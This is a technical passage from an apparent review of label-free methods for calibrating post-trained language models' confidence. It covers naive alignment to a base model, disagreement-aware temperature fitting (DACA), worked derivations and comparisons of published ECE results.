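If the base model were over-confident by 4 points, this would offset a 4-point gain in accuracy, and the post-trained model would be calibrated on average by luck. A base model that is under-confident, as base models are in step-by-step mathematics, would make the post-trained model's under-confidence worse.

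Published ECE figures often don't show which of these applies, and some can't. For example, the ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported for base models on MMLU covers the probabilities of all four options. Those probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one option is correct, so the average probability and the average share of correct options are both 0.25 for every model. The signed gap on this measure is therefore always zero, whether or not the model is over-confident in the answers it chooses.

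In some tasks, the base model is the worse calibrated of the two. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by what the user wants, with no worked examples in the prompt. In three of eight comparable pairs, the base model had the higher ECE:

| Model | Base model's ECE | Post-trained model's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 8.5% |
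| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6% | 32.9% |

The study only approximated confidence from free text, so the figures may not apply to option probabilities. Still, matching either Qwen model's confidence to its base version's on this task would probably have worsened its calibration.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* includes a theorem about imperfect references, for a method that adjusts the post-trained model's probabilities without fitting a temperature. The method is guaranteed to help only if the improvement it would bring with a perfect reference exceeds a penalty for the reference's calibration error. Naive alignment involves the same trade-off but has no such guarantee.

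If post-training lowers accuracy, the copied confidence is too high rather than too low. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, post-training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions by 9.7 points. The base model's ECE was 1.8%, so its average confidence was within 1.8 points of its accuracy. Copying that confidence would have left the post-trained model over-confident by between 7.9 and 11.5 points. That is much better than its actual ECE of 26.2%, but lowering the temperature would make the over-confidence worse.

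### How large the gap is in practice

Estimating the gap for real models requires the accuracy of the base and post-trained versions under the same prompt, because a change of format could otherwise look like an effect of post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report these accuracies for six pairs of models on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template. The last two columns of the table show the signed gap that would result if the base model were calibrated and the post-trained model copied the base model's average confidence.

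| Model | Base accuracy | Post-trained accuracy, plain prompt | Implied gap, plain prompt | Implied gap, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | −6.0 points | −6.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | −4.6 points | −5.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | −2.1 points | −5.3 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | −0.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | −7.5 points | −8.7 points |
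| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | −1.4 points | −1.5 points |
| Average | 68.1% | 71.8% | −3.7 points | −4.8 points |

Accuracy rises in all six pairs, so none shows the reversal that Huang and colleagues found with factual questions. The smaller model in each family gains more, which suggests that this cause of under-confidence matters most for small models. With the chat template, the average gap is about a point larger. This figure is more relevant to most users, who normally use the post-trained model with its template.

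The individual figures are probably rough. Of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report, 15 are multiples of 1/285 after rounding, which suggests that most of the tests used only 285 questions, or five per MMLU subject. The standard error of a single gain would then be two to three points, depending on how often exactly one of the two models is right. Gains of 0.7 or 1.4 points could easily be noise, while gains of 6.0 and 7.5 points are less likely to be.

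The gap can be much larger if the reference is not the post-trained model's own base model. The derivation doesn't require the two models to be related, and a weaker reference makes the difference in accuracy larger. This matters for closed models, whose base versions are usually not public. Luo and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and two other small base models as references for GPT-4o, though they fitted the temperature on agreement examples only. If the base Gemma 3 4B were calibrated and the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B in the table copied its average confidence, the Llama model would be under-confident by 29 points.

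Llama 3.1 8B would be under-confident by about 6 points with its own base model as the reference. When Luo, Wang and colleagues applied naive alignment to the same pair in 2026, the resulting ECE was 10.3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts and question sets differed and the ECE can exceed the signed gap. But if the model was under-confident in that test, as seems likely, the gain in accuracy may explain only part of the error. Naive alignment also doesn't copy the base model's average confidence exactly, and examples on which the models disagree can push the fitted temperature well above the level that would match their average confidences.

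## Second cause: disagreement examples drive the shared temperature too high

The accuracy gap would exist even if the post-trained model copied the base model's confidence perfectly. Naive alignment can't do this because it has only one temperature to adjust. Where the two models choose different answers, no temperature makes their probabilities match. Trying to match them raises the temperature for every question, including those where the models agree.

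### Why a temperature can't copy a different answer

Suppose the post-trained model prefers option A to option B, with logits of 2 and 0, while the base model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.7. A correction that copied the base model's confidence in its preferred option would give A a probability of 0.7. But the KL divergence compares the two models option by option, so the target for A is 0.3. No temperature can reach that target, because dividing both logits by a positive number leaves A's logit higher and its probability above 0.5.

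| Temperature | Post-trained model's probability for A | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Every increase in temperature brings a small improvement, so on this question alone there is no best finite temperature.

A shared temperature also can't flatten the probabilities on one question without flattening them on the others. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even on every input. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a model's answer. A more flexible linear correction could move the post-trained model towards the base model's preference, but it would change some answers and might undo some of the gains from post-training.

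Even a separate temperature for every prediction leaves much of the mismatch between a model and its reference. *TempQuant* (2026) measures this by comparing language models whose weights are stored at lower precision with the uncompressed originals. For one compressed model, the best temperature at each step removed 73% of the KL divergence at a sampling temperature of 0.3, but only 33% at a sampling temperature of 1. Naive alignment is even more restricted because it uses one temperature for all questions.

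### A two-option example

Suppose the models agree on 70% of questions and disagree on the other 30%. Each question has two options, and the logit gap is the distance between the post-trained model's two logits. The last three columns give the post-trained model's confidence at three temperatures.

| | Logit gap | Base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer | T = 1 | T = 2.9 | T = 4.0 |
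|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree (70%) | 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Models disagree (30%) | 2 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Fitting on the agreement examples alone requires 4/T = ln(0.8/0.2), which gives a temperature of 2.9 and matches the base model's confidence exactly. Fitting on the disagreement examples alone gives an infinite temperature, as in the previous table. Fitting on all the examples gives a temperature of about 4.0, which lowers confidence on the agreement examples from 0.80 to 0.73, even though those examples and their targets are unchanged.

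Even a few disagreement examples raise the temperature here. Divergence on the agreement examples is lowest at 2.9, and the curve is flat there, so a slightly higher temperature barely increases it. Divergence on the disagreement examples still falls steadily, so the fitted temperature rises until a further increase would add as much divergence on the agreement examples as it removes on the disagreement examples. The next table varies the shares of these two kinds of question.

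| Disagreement rate | Fitted temperature | Confidence on agreed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 0.66 |
| 75% or more | Infinite | 0.50 |

*SupportCal* reports median disagreement rates for MedMCQA and MathQA that are close to those in the 30% and 50% rows. At such rates, the temperature would usually be finite but too high.

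The post-trained model's certainty on the disagreement examples matters as much as their number. If the logit gap on these examples were 4 instead of 2 and the disagreement rate stayed at 30%, the fitted temperature would be 6.5 and confidence on the agreed questions would be 0.65. Over-confident models have large logit gaps, so naive alignment is most likely to overshoot on the models that most need correcting.

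### The temperature curves for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat

In their 2025 paper, Luo and colleagues tracked the temperature of Yi-1.5-9B-Chat during fitting, using the same two MMLU subjects as in their reliability diagram. They fitted it three times:

- On the disagreement examples alone, the temperature climbed gradually to a very high value.
- On the agreement examples alone, it settled at a more moderate one.
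- On all the questions, it ended higher than on the agreement examples alone.

This is the same order as in the two-option example.

The end point of the disagreement curve has little meaning because it depends on when the fitting stopped. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.05 for 400 passes through the data. Adam usually changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate at each step, and the dataset is small enough that each pass is one step. If the temperature started at 1 and the optimiser adjusted it directly, it could have reached at most about 21, even if the true optimum was infinite. In practice, 21 is already extreme. For an answer whose logit is 4 above those of three equal rivals, raising the temperature from 1 to 21 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.29, close to the 0.25 of a random guess.

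The curves are good evidence of the mechanism, but they don't reliably show how large its effect usually is. They come from a single model, and the two subjects have only 19 validation questions between them, so a disagreement set drawn from those would contain perhaps half a dozen questions.

### Proposition 3.3 and where it fails

Luo and colleagues support the curves with Proposition 3.3, which concerns a single question with k options. According to the proposition, if the post-trained model chooses option c and the base model gives c a probability below 1/k, the temperature that minimizes the KL divergence is infinite.

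The proof uses the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant. As the temperature approaches zero, the post-trained model puts all its probability on c and the cross-entropy goes to infinity. As the temperature goes to infinity, the probabilities become equal and the cross-entropy approaches ln k. These limits don't determine where the minimum is, because the cross-entropy could fall below ln k at some finite temperature and then rise again. Luo and colleagues rule this out by "assuming" that the cross-entropy decreases as the temperature rises, which is what they needed to prove. They argue informally that an even distribution is "typically" a better match for the base model than one concentrated on c.

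The assumption is correct when there are two options. The post-trained model's probability for c is above 0.5 at every finite temperature and the base model's is below 0.5, so raising the temperature always brings them closer. Every two-option disagreement also meets the proposition's condition, except for exact ties.

The proposition can fail when there are four options. For example, the post-trained model might narrow the choice to A and B and slightly prefer A, while the base model clearly prefers B.

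| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model's logits | 3 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-trained model, T = 1 | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Post-trained model, T = 0.86 | 0.513 | 0.456 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The best temperature is about 0.86, although the proposition implies an infinite one because the base model gives A only 0.20, which is below 1/4. This temperature raises the post-trained model's confidence from 0.499 to 0.513. Both models give C and D very little probability, and the base model gives them even less. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from C and D to A and B, which reduces the cross-entropy, whereas an infinite temperature would give C and D a quarter each. The cross-entropy is 0.83 at the best temperature and 1.39 (ln 4) at the infinite one.

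A question can also have an infinite optimum without meeting the condition. Suppose that for options A to D, the post-trained model's logits are 3, 0, 2 and 2, and the base model's probabilities are 0.30, 0.68, 0.01 and 0.01. The proposition doesn't apply, because the base model gives the chosen answer, A, a probability above 1/4. The best temperature is still infinite, because the base model gives most of its probability to B, which the post-trained model ranks last, and almost none to C and D, which the post-trained model ranks just below A.

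The probability of the chosen answer and the ranking of the other options therefore both affect whether a disagreement example favours extreme flattening.

### When the best temperature is finite

In *SupportCal*, published in September 2026, Luo and colleagues give the exact condition. It is easiest to derive with the *inverse temperature*, β = 1/T, so that an infinite temperature becomes β = 0. For one question, let zᵢ be the post-trained model's logits, qᵢ(β) its probabilities at inverse temperature β and pᵢ the base model's probabilities. The KL divergence is then

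L(β) = constant + ln Σᵢ exp(βzᵢ) − β Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ

The constant depends only on the base model. The rest of the derivation has four steps.

1. The slope of L is Σᵢ qᵢ(β)zᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ. Each sum is an expected logit, meaning an average of the post-trained model's logits. The first sum weights them by the post-trained model's probabilities and the second by the base model's.
2. The slope of this slope is the variance of the logits under qᵢ(β). A variance is never negative, so L is convex. As β increases, the curve may fall and then rise, but it can't rise and then fall.
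3. At β = 0 all the options have equal probability, so the first sum is the plain mean of the logits, z̄. The slope there is z̄ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ.
4. If this slope is negative, moving away from infinite temperature lowers the divergence. The slope eventually turns positive, because at large β the post-trained model puts nearly all its weight on its largest logit, while the base model always leaves some weight on smaller ones. The curve therefore has a single minimum at a finite temperature. If the slope at β = 0 is zero or positive, the curve never falls, and the best temperature is infinite.

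Luo and colleagues call the quantity that decides between these cases the *boundary margin*:

m = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ − z̄

The margin is the expected logit under the base model minus the plain mean logit. Over a set of questions, the slopes are averaged, and so are the margins. If the post-trained model's logits are not all equal on every question, the fitted temperature is finite exactly when the weighted average of the margins is positive. Naive alignment weights all questions equally, while SupportCal gives disagreement examples less weight.

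The condition accounts for all the examples so far:

| Example | Expected logit under the base model | Plain mean logit | Margin | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, models agree | 3.20 | 2.00 | +1.20 | 2.9 |
| Two options, models disagree | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 | Infinite |
| Mix of 70% and 30% | 2.42 | 1.70 | +0.72 | 4.0 |
| Logits 3, 2.9, 0, 0 | 2.86 | 1.48 | +1.39 | 0.86 |
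| Logits 3, 0, 2, 2 | 0.94 | 1.75 | −0.81 | Infinite |

Proposition 3.3 holds when the post-trained model has no preference among the options it rejects. In that case, the rejected options all have the same logit, and the chosen option's logit is higher by some amount g. The margin is then g · (p_c − 1/k), which is negative exactly when the base model gives the chosen answer a probability below 1/k. Two-option questions always meet this condition because there is only one rejected option. Four-option questions often don't, because a model that gets a question wrong has often narrowed it down to two plausible answers.

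Luo and colleagues found both positive and negative margins among the disagreement examples in all three datasets they tested: MedMCQA, MathQA and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. A positive margin means that an example's own best temperature is finite. The example lowers the shared temperature only if its best temperature is below the current fit, as with the 0.86 in the table. Not every disagreement example therefore raises the shared temperature, but the curves for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat suggest that their combined effect is to raise it.

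Fitting the temperature with labels produces a similar balance. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that, at the fitted temperature, the average logit of the correct options equals the average expected logit under the model's own probabilities. But fitting with labels can also drive the temperature too low. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model answers every calibration question correctly, the best temperature is zero, which would make the model completely certain of everything. They consider this a real danger when the labelled set is small. Naive alignment can't drive the temperature to zero, because the base model always gives the other options some probability, but it can drive it to infinity.

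The balance of expected logits has another consequence, which *TempQuant* states for a single prediction and which holds equally for averages over many questions. At a finite optimum,

entropy of the corrected model = entropy of the reference + remaining KL divergence

Entropy, −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The fit therefore makes the post-trained model more uncertain on average than the base model, and the difference in average entropy equals the divergence that remains after fitting. In the 70/30 example, the base model's average entropy is 0.534 and the remaining divergence is 0.073, so the corrected model's average entropy is 0.607. The disagreement examples account for 0.064 of that 0.073. With more than two options, higher entropy usually, but not always, means lower confidence in the top answer.

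### How the two causes add up

The accuracy gap comes from the target, while the excess temperature comes from the fit, which leaves average confidence below the base model's. The two effects add:

signed gap = base model's own signed gap + (a_base − a_post) + (average confidence after fitting − base model's average confidence)

In the 70/30 example, the base model's average confidence is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.77. Suppose its accuracy is also 77%, so that its own signed gap is zero. The table shows the post-trained model's signed gap, in percentage points, for three possible accuracies. The fit in the top row chooses the temperature at which the post-trained model's average confidence equals the base model's. (Mattei and Loureiro describe a labelled version of this method, which matches average confidence to accuracy.)

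| How the temperature is chosen | Temperature | Average confidence | Accuracy 83% | Accuracy 77% | Accuracy 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average confidence | 2.7 | 0.77 | −6 | 0 | +12 |
| KL divergence, agreement examples only | 2.9 | 0.76 | −7 | −1 | +11 |
| KL divergence, all examples | 4.0 | 0.70 | −13 | −7 | +5 |

If post-training raises accuracy from 77% to 83%, naive alignment leaves the model under-confident by 13 points, of which 6 come from the accuracy gap and 7 from the temperature. If post-training leaves accuracy unchanged, only the 7 points from the temperature remain. The extra flattening therefore depends only on the two models choosing different answers, not on the post-trained model being more accurate than the base model.

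Disagreement examples raise the temperature, but the resulting under-confidence can appear on the questions where the models agree. With two options and an accuracy of 83%, the post-trained model must be right on about 93% of those questions and 60% of the ones where the models disagree. Naive alignment gives these groups confidences of 0.73 and 0.62, so the model is under-confident by 20 points on the first group and slightly over-confident on the second.

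In the 65% column, post-training has made the model worse, and the two effects partly cancel. This column is less artificial than it looks, because it describes a base model that is calibrated on each group separately. The base model's confidence of 0.70 on the disagreement examples then matches its accuracy, and the post-trained model is right on only 30% of them. Naive alignment leaves the post-trained model over-confident by 5 points overall but under-confident by 7 points on the agreed questions. An excessive temperature can therefore do harm without making the overall signed gap negative.

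Unlike the accuracy gap, the effect of the temperature can be measured without labels. Anyone who runs naive alignment already has both models' probabilities and can compare their average confidence before and after the fit. If the corrected model's average confidence is well below the base model's, the temperature has lowered it past the level it was meant to match.

Published results rarely include this comparison, but one pair comes close to isolating the effect. In the 2026 test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Luo and colleagues found that ECE was 2.5 points higher after fitting on all questions than after fitting on agreement examples only. Both fits used the same two models, so the accuracy gap was identical and only the temperature can explain the difference. If the model was under-confident after both fits, including the disagreement examples lowered its average confidence by roughly 2.5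 points. That is less than the 6-point difference in the 70/30 example, where the disagreement examples have only two options and always favour an infinite temperature.

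## Fitting on agreement examples only

If disagreement examples push the temperature too high, the simplest remedy is to leave them out of the fit. Luo and colleagues introduced this method at NeurIPS 2025 as *Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment* (DACA). DACA removes most of the excess temperature, but the accuracy gap remains. The corrected model can end up under-confident or over-confident, depending on how it behaves on the questions left out of the fit.

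### The loss function

For a question x, Luo and colleagues multiply the KL divergence of naive alignment by an indicator:

L(T; x) = 1(both models choose the same answer) · Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · ln( pᵢ(x) / qᵢ(x, T) )

The indicator is 1 on an agreement example and 0 on a disagreement example, so disagreement examples don't affect the fitted temperature. The other steps are the same as in naive alignment. Changing the temperature never changes an answer, so the set of agreement examples stays the same throughout the fit. The fitted temperature applies to every later question, including those on which the base model would have disagreed.

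Luo and colleagues note that the method requires an extra run of the base model and discards some questions. They consider the lost questions acceptable because unlabelled questions are plentiful. But at the median disagreement rate that *SupportCal* reports for MathQA, the method discards almost half of the questions.

The same indicator works with more flexible corrections. *Vector scaling* gives each option's logit its own multiplier, and *matrix scaling* lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones. On MedMCQA, agreement-only vector scaling lowered the ECE of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 19.4% to 3.8%, and matrix scaling lowered it to 3.7%. A single temperature lowered it to 3.5%, so the extra parameters did not help. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with an ECE of 4.1% for vector scaling, 4.4% for matrix scaling and 3.9% for a single temperature.

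These corrections can also change the model's answers, and the indicator in Luo and colleagues' loss compares the base model's answer with the post-trained model's corrected answer. A correction that made the two models disagree on every question would therefore have a loss of zero. Gradient-based fitting is unlikely to find this solution because the indicator provides no gradient, but it would be safer to choose the agreement examples before the fit and keep them fixed.

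### Results on multiple-choice questions

In their main test, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 MMLU subjects and used five wordings of the prompt. They compared DACA with ordinary temperature scaling, which uses labels, and with CAPE, an older label-free method that combines the model's predictions over several orderings of the answer options. The figures are ECE, averaged over subjects.

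| Model | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.7% | 13.9% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 11.5% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.2% | 10.3% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.9% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| Average of all eleven models | 20.0% | 11.5% | 8.9% | 8.7% |

DACA, which uses no labels, beat labelled scaling on four of the eleven models and came close on the rest. This result means less than it seems to, partly because the measure is noisy. The subjects average about 250 test questions each, and some have only 100, so even a well-calibrated model would have an ECE of several percent. Part of the error that remains after either method may therefore be noise.

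The other is that labelled scaling performs poorly with so few labels. College chemistry has eight validation questions. A model that is right 75% of the time has a 10% chance of getting all eight right, which would drive the labelled fit's temperature towards zero. DACA avoids this problem because each question supplies the base model's whole probability distribution instead of a single right-or-wrong result. But if the base model's confidence is wrong on the agreement examples, DACA has a systematic error that more questions won't fix. Labelled scaling improves with more labels, so a fair comparison needs a larger labelled set.

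Luo and colleagues' other two datasets come closer to this. They used 30% of the questions for fitting and 70% for testing, over five random splits. On MedMCQA, DACA and labelled scaling were within 0.2 points of each other for all three models in the comparison, with ECEs between 1.7% and 4.1%. On MathQA, the results for five Qwen2.5 models were more varied:

| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
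|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 32.8% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 22.2% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 30.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

These ties are better evidence than those on MMLU. The mathematics model is the clear exception, with more than twice the error it has under labelled scaling. The apparent win for the 14B model is doubtful because its Brier score is better under labelled scaling (0.213 against 0.220).

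The error that remains after DACA depends little on how over-confident the model was to begin with. On MedMCQA, the three Llama-3.1-8B versions from successive stages of post-training started with errors of 14.9%, 25.1% and 25.2%, which DACA reduced to 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0%. This makes sense, since DACA fits all three to the same base model.

In Luo and colleagues' selective-answering test on MedMCQA, DACA improved accuracy more at higher confidence thresholds. Most of the improvement must come from accepting fewer answers, but answers with confidence above 0.9 are also more likely to be right at least 90% of the time.

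### Retests with more questions

Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the pooled MMLU questions, using about 4,200 of them for fitting. The gap between the methods was much wider than in the subject-by-subject test.

| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
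| Gemma-3-27B-Instruct | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% |

Labelled scaling also chooses a single temperature, so a much better temperature existed for all three models. The Llama result is somewhat pessimistic for DACA, which had an ECE between 5.1% and 6.4% with three other wordings of the prompt. But labelled scaling stayed below 2% with every wording. In the same paper, DACA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only from 11.3% to 11.0%.

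Tan and colleagues, a separate group, found better results when they tested DACA on MMLU as a rival to their own method. DACA reduced ECE from 10.7% to 4.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 25.7% to 7.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 24.7% to 5.6% for Olmo2-7B-Instruct. On the last two models, labelled scaling did surprisingly badly, with an ECE of 22.6% and 17.1%. DACA did far better with a single temperature, so the labelled fit must have missed a much better temperature, perhaps because its labelled questions were few or differed from the test questions. The comparison therefore shows that DACA works on these models, but not that it is better than a properly fitted temperature.

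### Whether the repair is biased

Even a calibrated base model can be a biased target on agreement examples, because the two models tend to agree on easier questions. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the base model's confidence is always 0.70, but both models are right on 83% of the questions where they agree. DACA would set the post-trained model's confidence to 0.70 on those questions, which is 13 percentage points too low.

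The same temperature then applies to disagreement examples, where the post-trained model is less accurate and may be over-confident. Suppose its confidence there is 0.60 after correction. The next table keeps the base model's accuracy on these questions at 40% and varies the post-trained model's. (The last two rows need more than two options, so that both models can be wrong.)

| Post-trained model's accuracy where the models disagree | Signed gap where they agree | Signed gap where they disagree | Overall signed gap |
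|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −12.9 points | 0 | −9 points |
| 40% | −12.9 points | +20 points | −3 points |
| 25% | −12.9 points | +35 points | +1.5 points |

In the last row, the two errors nearly cancel in the signed gap, but the ECE could still be as high as 19.5%.

A short formula shows what decides the overall sign. Assume that the base model is calibrated over all questions and that the fit reproduces its average confidence on agreement examples. Let c_post be the corrected model's average confidence on disagreement examples and c_base the base model's. Then

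signed gap = π · (c_post − c_base) − (a_post − a_base)

The second term is the accuracy gap, and leaving out disagreement examples does not reduce it. The first term offsets it if the corrected model is still more confident than the base model where they disagree. This is plausible because a base model is often unsure about the questions where post-training changed the answer.

For example, suppose c_post is 0.60 and c_base is 0.40. With the median disagreement rate for MedMCQA, 28.9%, the first term is +5.8 points. Post-training added an average of 4.8 points of accuracy in the six MMLU comparisons by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. With that gain, the model would be over-confident by 1 point. With MathQA's disagreement rate, 46.7%, it would be over-confident by 4.5 points. If c_post were also 0.40, the first term would be zero and the model would be under-confident by the full 4.8 points.

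The first term needs no labels, so anyone who runs DACA can compute it. The second needs the accuracy of both models on the task. The published tables for DACA give the ECE but not the signed gap, so they don't show whether the remaining error is over-confidence or under-confidence.

One experiment suggests that fitting on agreement examples only can leave a model over-confident. In *SupportCal*, Luo and colleagues gradually returned disagreement examples to the fit on MedMCQA and MathQA. The average ECE fell at first and rose again only after they had returned more than about half of them. Disagreement examples usually raise the temperature, so the initial fall suggests that DACA's temperature was too low on average.

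### Models without a public base version

DACA doesn't require the reference to be the post-trained model's own base model, so it can be used on models available only through an API, provided the API returns the probabilities of the answer letters. The logarithms of those probabilities can replace the logits, because the softmax gives the same result for both at any temperature.

Luo and colleagues calibrated OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA with three small, unrelated base models. Its uncorrected ECE was 21.2%.

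| Reference | Reference's own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4% | 7.0% |

The same three references reduced the ECE of DeepSeek-V3 from 20.5% to between 6.7% and 7.1%. The figure with Qwen2.5-7B as the reference matches Qwen2.5-7B's own ECE to the third decimal, so it may be a copying error. Luo and colleagues conclude that better-calibrated references give better results. The order of the results supports this, but the differences are small, and Gemma-3-12B is also the largest of the three references, so its advantage may come from accuracy rather than calibration.

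A small reference model makes the accuracy gap larger, which pushes GPT-4o towards under-confidence. A small reference probably also disagrees with GPT-4o more often, and GPT-4o's higher confidence on those questions would push it towards over-confidence. An ECE of 7–8% means that GPT-4o's average confidence is at most 8 points above or below its accuracy, but it doesn't show which effect is stronger. Luo and colleagues report no results for temperature scaling with labelled data for either model, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error a better temperature could remove.

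### Open-ended answers through a yes-or-no check

Open-ended questions have no answer options for the two models to agree on, so Luo and colleagues asked each model whether the post-trained model's answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. An agreement example is one on which both models answer "Yes" or both answer "No". The researchers tested this method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with the base Qwen2.5-32B as the reference for all the Qwen models and the base Llama-3-70B for both Llama models.

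| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score after | Negative log-likelihood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.9% | 6.2% | 0.253 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 47.2% | 25.4% | 0.331 | 0.918 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 31.0% | 5.2% | 0.252 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46.2% | 17.5% | 0.277 | 0.754 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 37.6% | 11.2% | 0.271 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 42.5% | 17.0% | 0.278 | 0.761 |
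| Always reporting 0.5 | – | – | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Luo and colleagues highlight the 32B model, which has the best result of the six. Four of the models still have an ECE above 11%.

The last row, which follows from the definitions of the two scores, shows that a model reporting 0.5 for every answer would have a better Brier score and log-likelihood than any of the corrected models. DACA greatly reduced false certainty, but the remaining confidence is of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

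The last row also shows that DACA corrected too little on this task. With two options, an infinite temperature gives 0.5 on every question, so that row is the score at infinite temperature. As the temperature falls from infinity, the negative log-likelihood either rises throughout or falls to a single minimum and then rises. All six corrected models score worse than 0.693, so they must be past any minimum, which means their temperatures are too low and their probabilities still too extreme. The difference is clear for four of the models, but for the 7B and 32B Qwen models it is close to the variation between runs.

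### Where it works badly

*SupportCal* contains the broadest independent retest of DACA, although Luo and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Across twelve models on MedMCQA, DACA lowered the average ECE from 31.9% to 6.7%, far below CAPE's 18.0%. Across seven models on MathQA, DACA lowered the average from 26.4% to 7.8%, but CAPE reached 7.5% and beat DACA on four of the seven. CAPE has to run the model several times on every question, while DACA needs no extra runs after the fit.

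In the retest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct again had a weak result on MathQA, with an ECE of 7.4% after DACA, compared with 7.5% in the original paper. CAPE reached 2.6%. The worst case was Yi-1.5-9B, whose ECE on MathQA fell from 37.3% but was still 19.8%. On MedMCQA, the same model had the lowest error of all twelve, 2.7%. A pair of models that does well on one task may therefore do badly on another, and checking this requires the labels that the method is meant to avoid. Part of Yi's MathQA error comes from the choice of questions rather than the base model, since SupportCal's own method uses the same base model as its target and reaches 11.3%.

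DACA also did poorly on TweetEval, a test in which models classify the sentiment of tweets. Its ECE across six models ranged from 13.8% to 21.7% and averaged 16.6%.

The results for Gemma-3-27B-Instruct on MedMCQA conflict. *SupportCal* reports that DACA lowered ECE from 30.1% to 3.9%, and the original paper reports a drop from 28.9% to 4.8% for the version with vector scaling. In the 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues, DACA lowered ECE only from 37.1% to 26.9%, while labelled scaling reached 6.9%. The uncorrected ECE was higher in that paper, so its test probably used a different prompt or read the model's probabilities differently. The paper also lists Gemma's uncorrected MMLU figures under Qwen2.5-14B in a second table, so its numbers call for some care. Its 16.8% for Gemma on MMLU may have the same cause as the 26.9%, and treating either as typical of the method would be risky.

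In all of these tests, the model gives a short answer or judges one. The evidence is less direct for models that reason at length before answering. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used base models to score the answers of five Qwen3 reasoning models, but without DACA's temperature fit. On all five datasets, the base models' scores were a poorer guide to correctness than the agreement among repeated answers from the reasoning model.

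## Keeping disagreement examples with a smaller weight or a different loss

Luo and colleagues proposed fitting the temperature only on agreement examples, which discards a median of 28.9% of the questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% in MathQA. The discarded questions tend to be the harder ones. Two methods from 2026 keep them but limit their effect on the temperature. SupportCal gives them smaller weights, and Dual-Align replaces part of their loss with a measure taken from inside the two models.

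The research groups are easy to confuse because their lead researchers share the surname Luo. Linhan Luo of the University of Sydney led the work on SupportCal, and Beier Luo of the Southern University of Science and Technology led the work on agreement-only fitting and Dual-Align.

### Putting disagreement examples back

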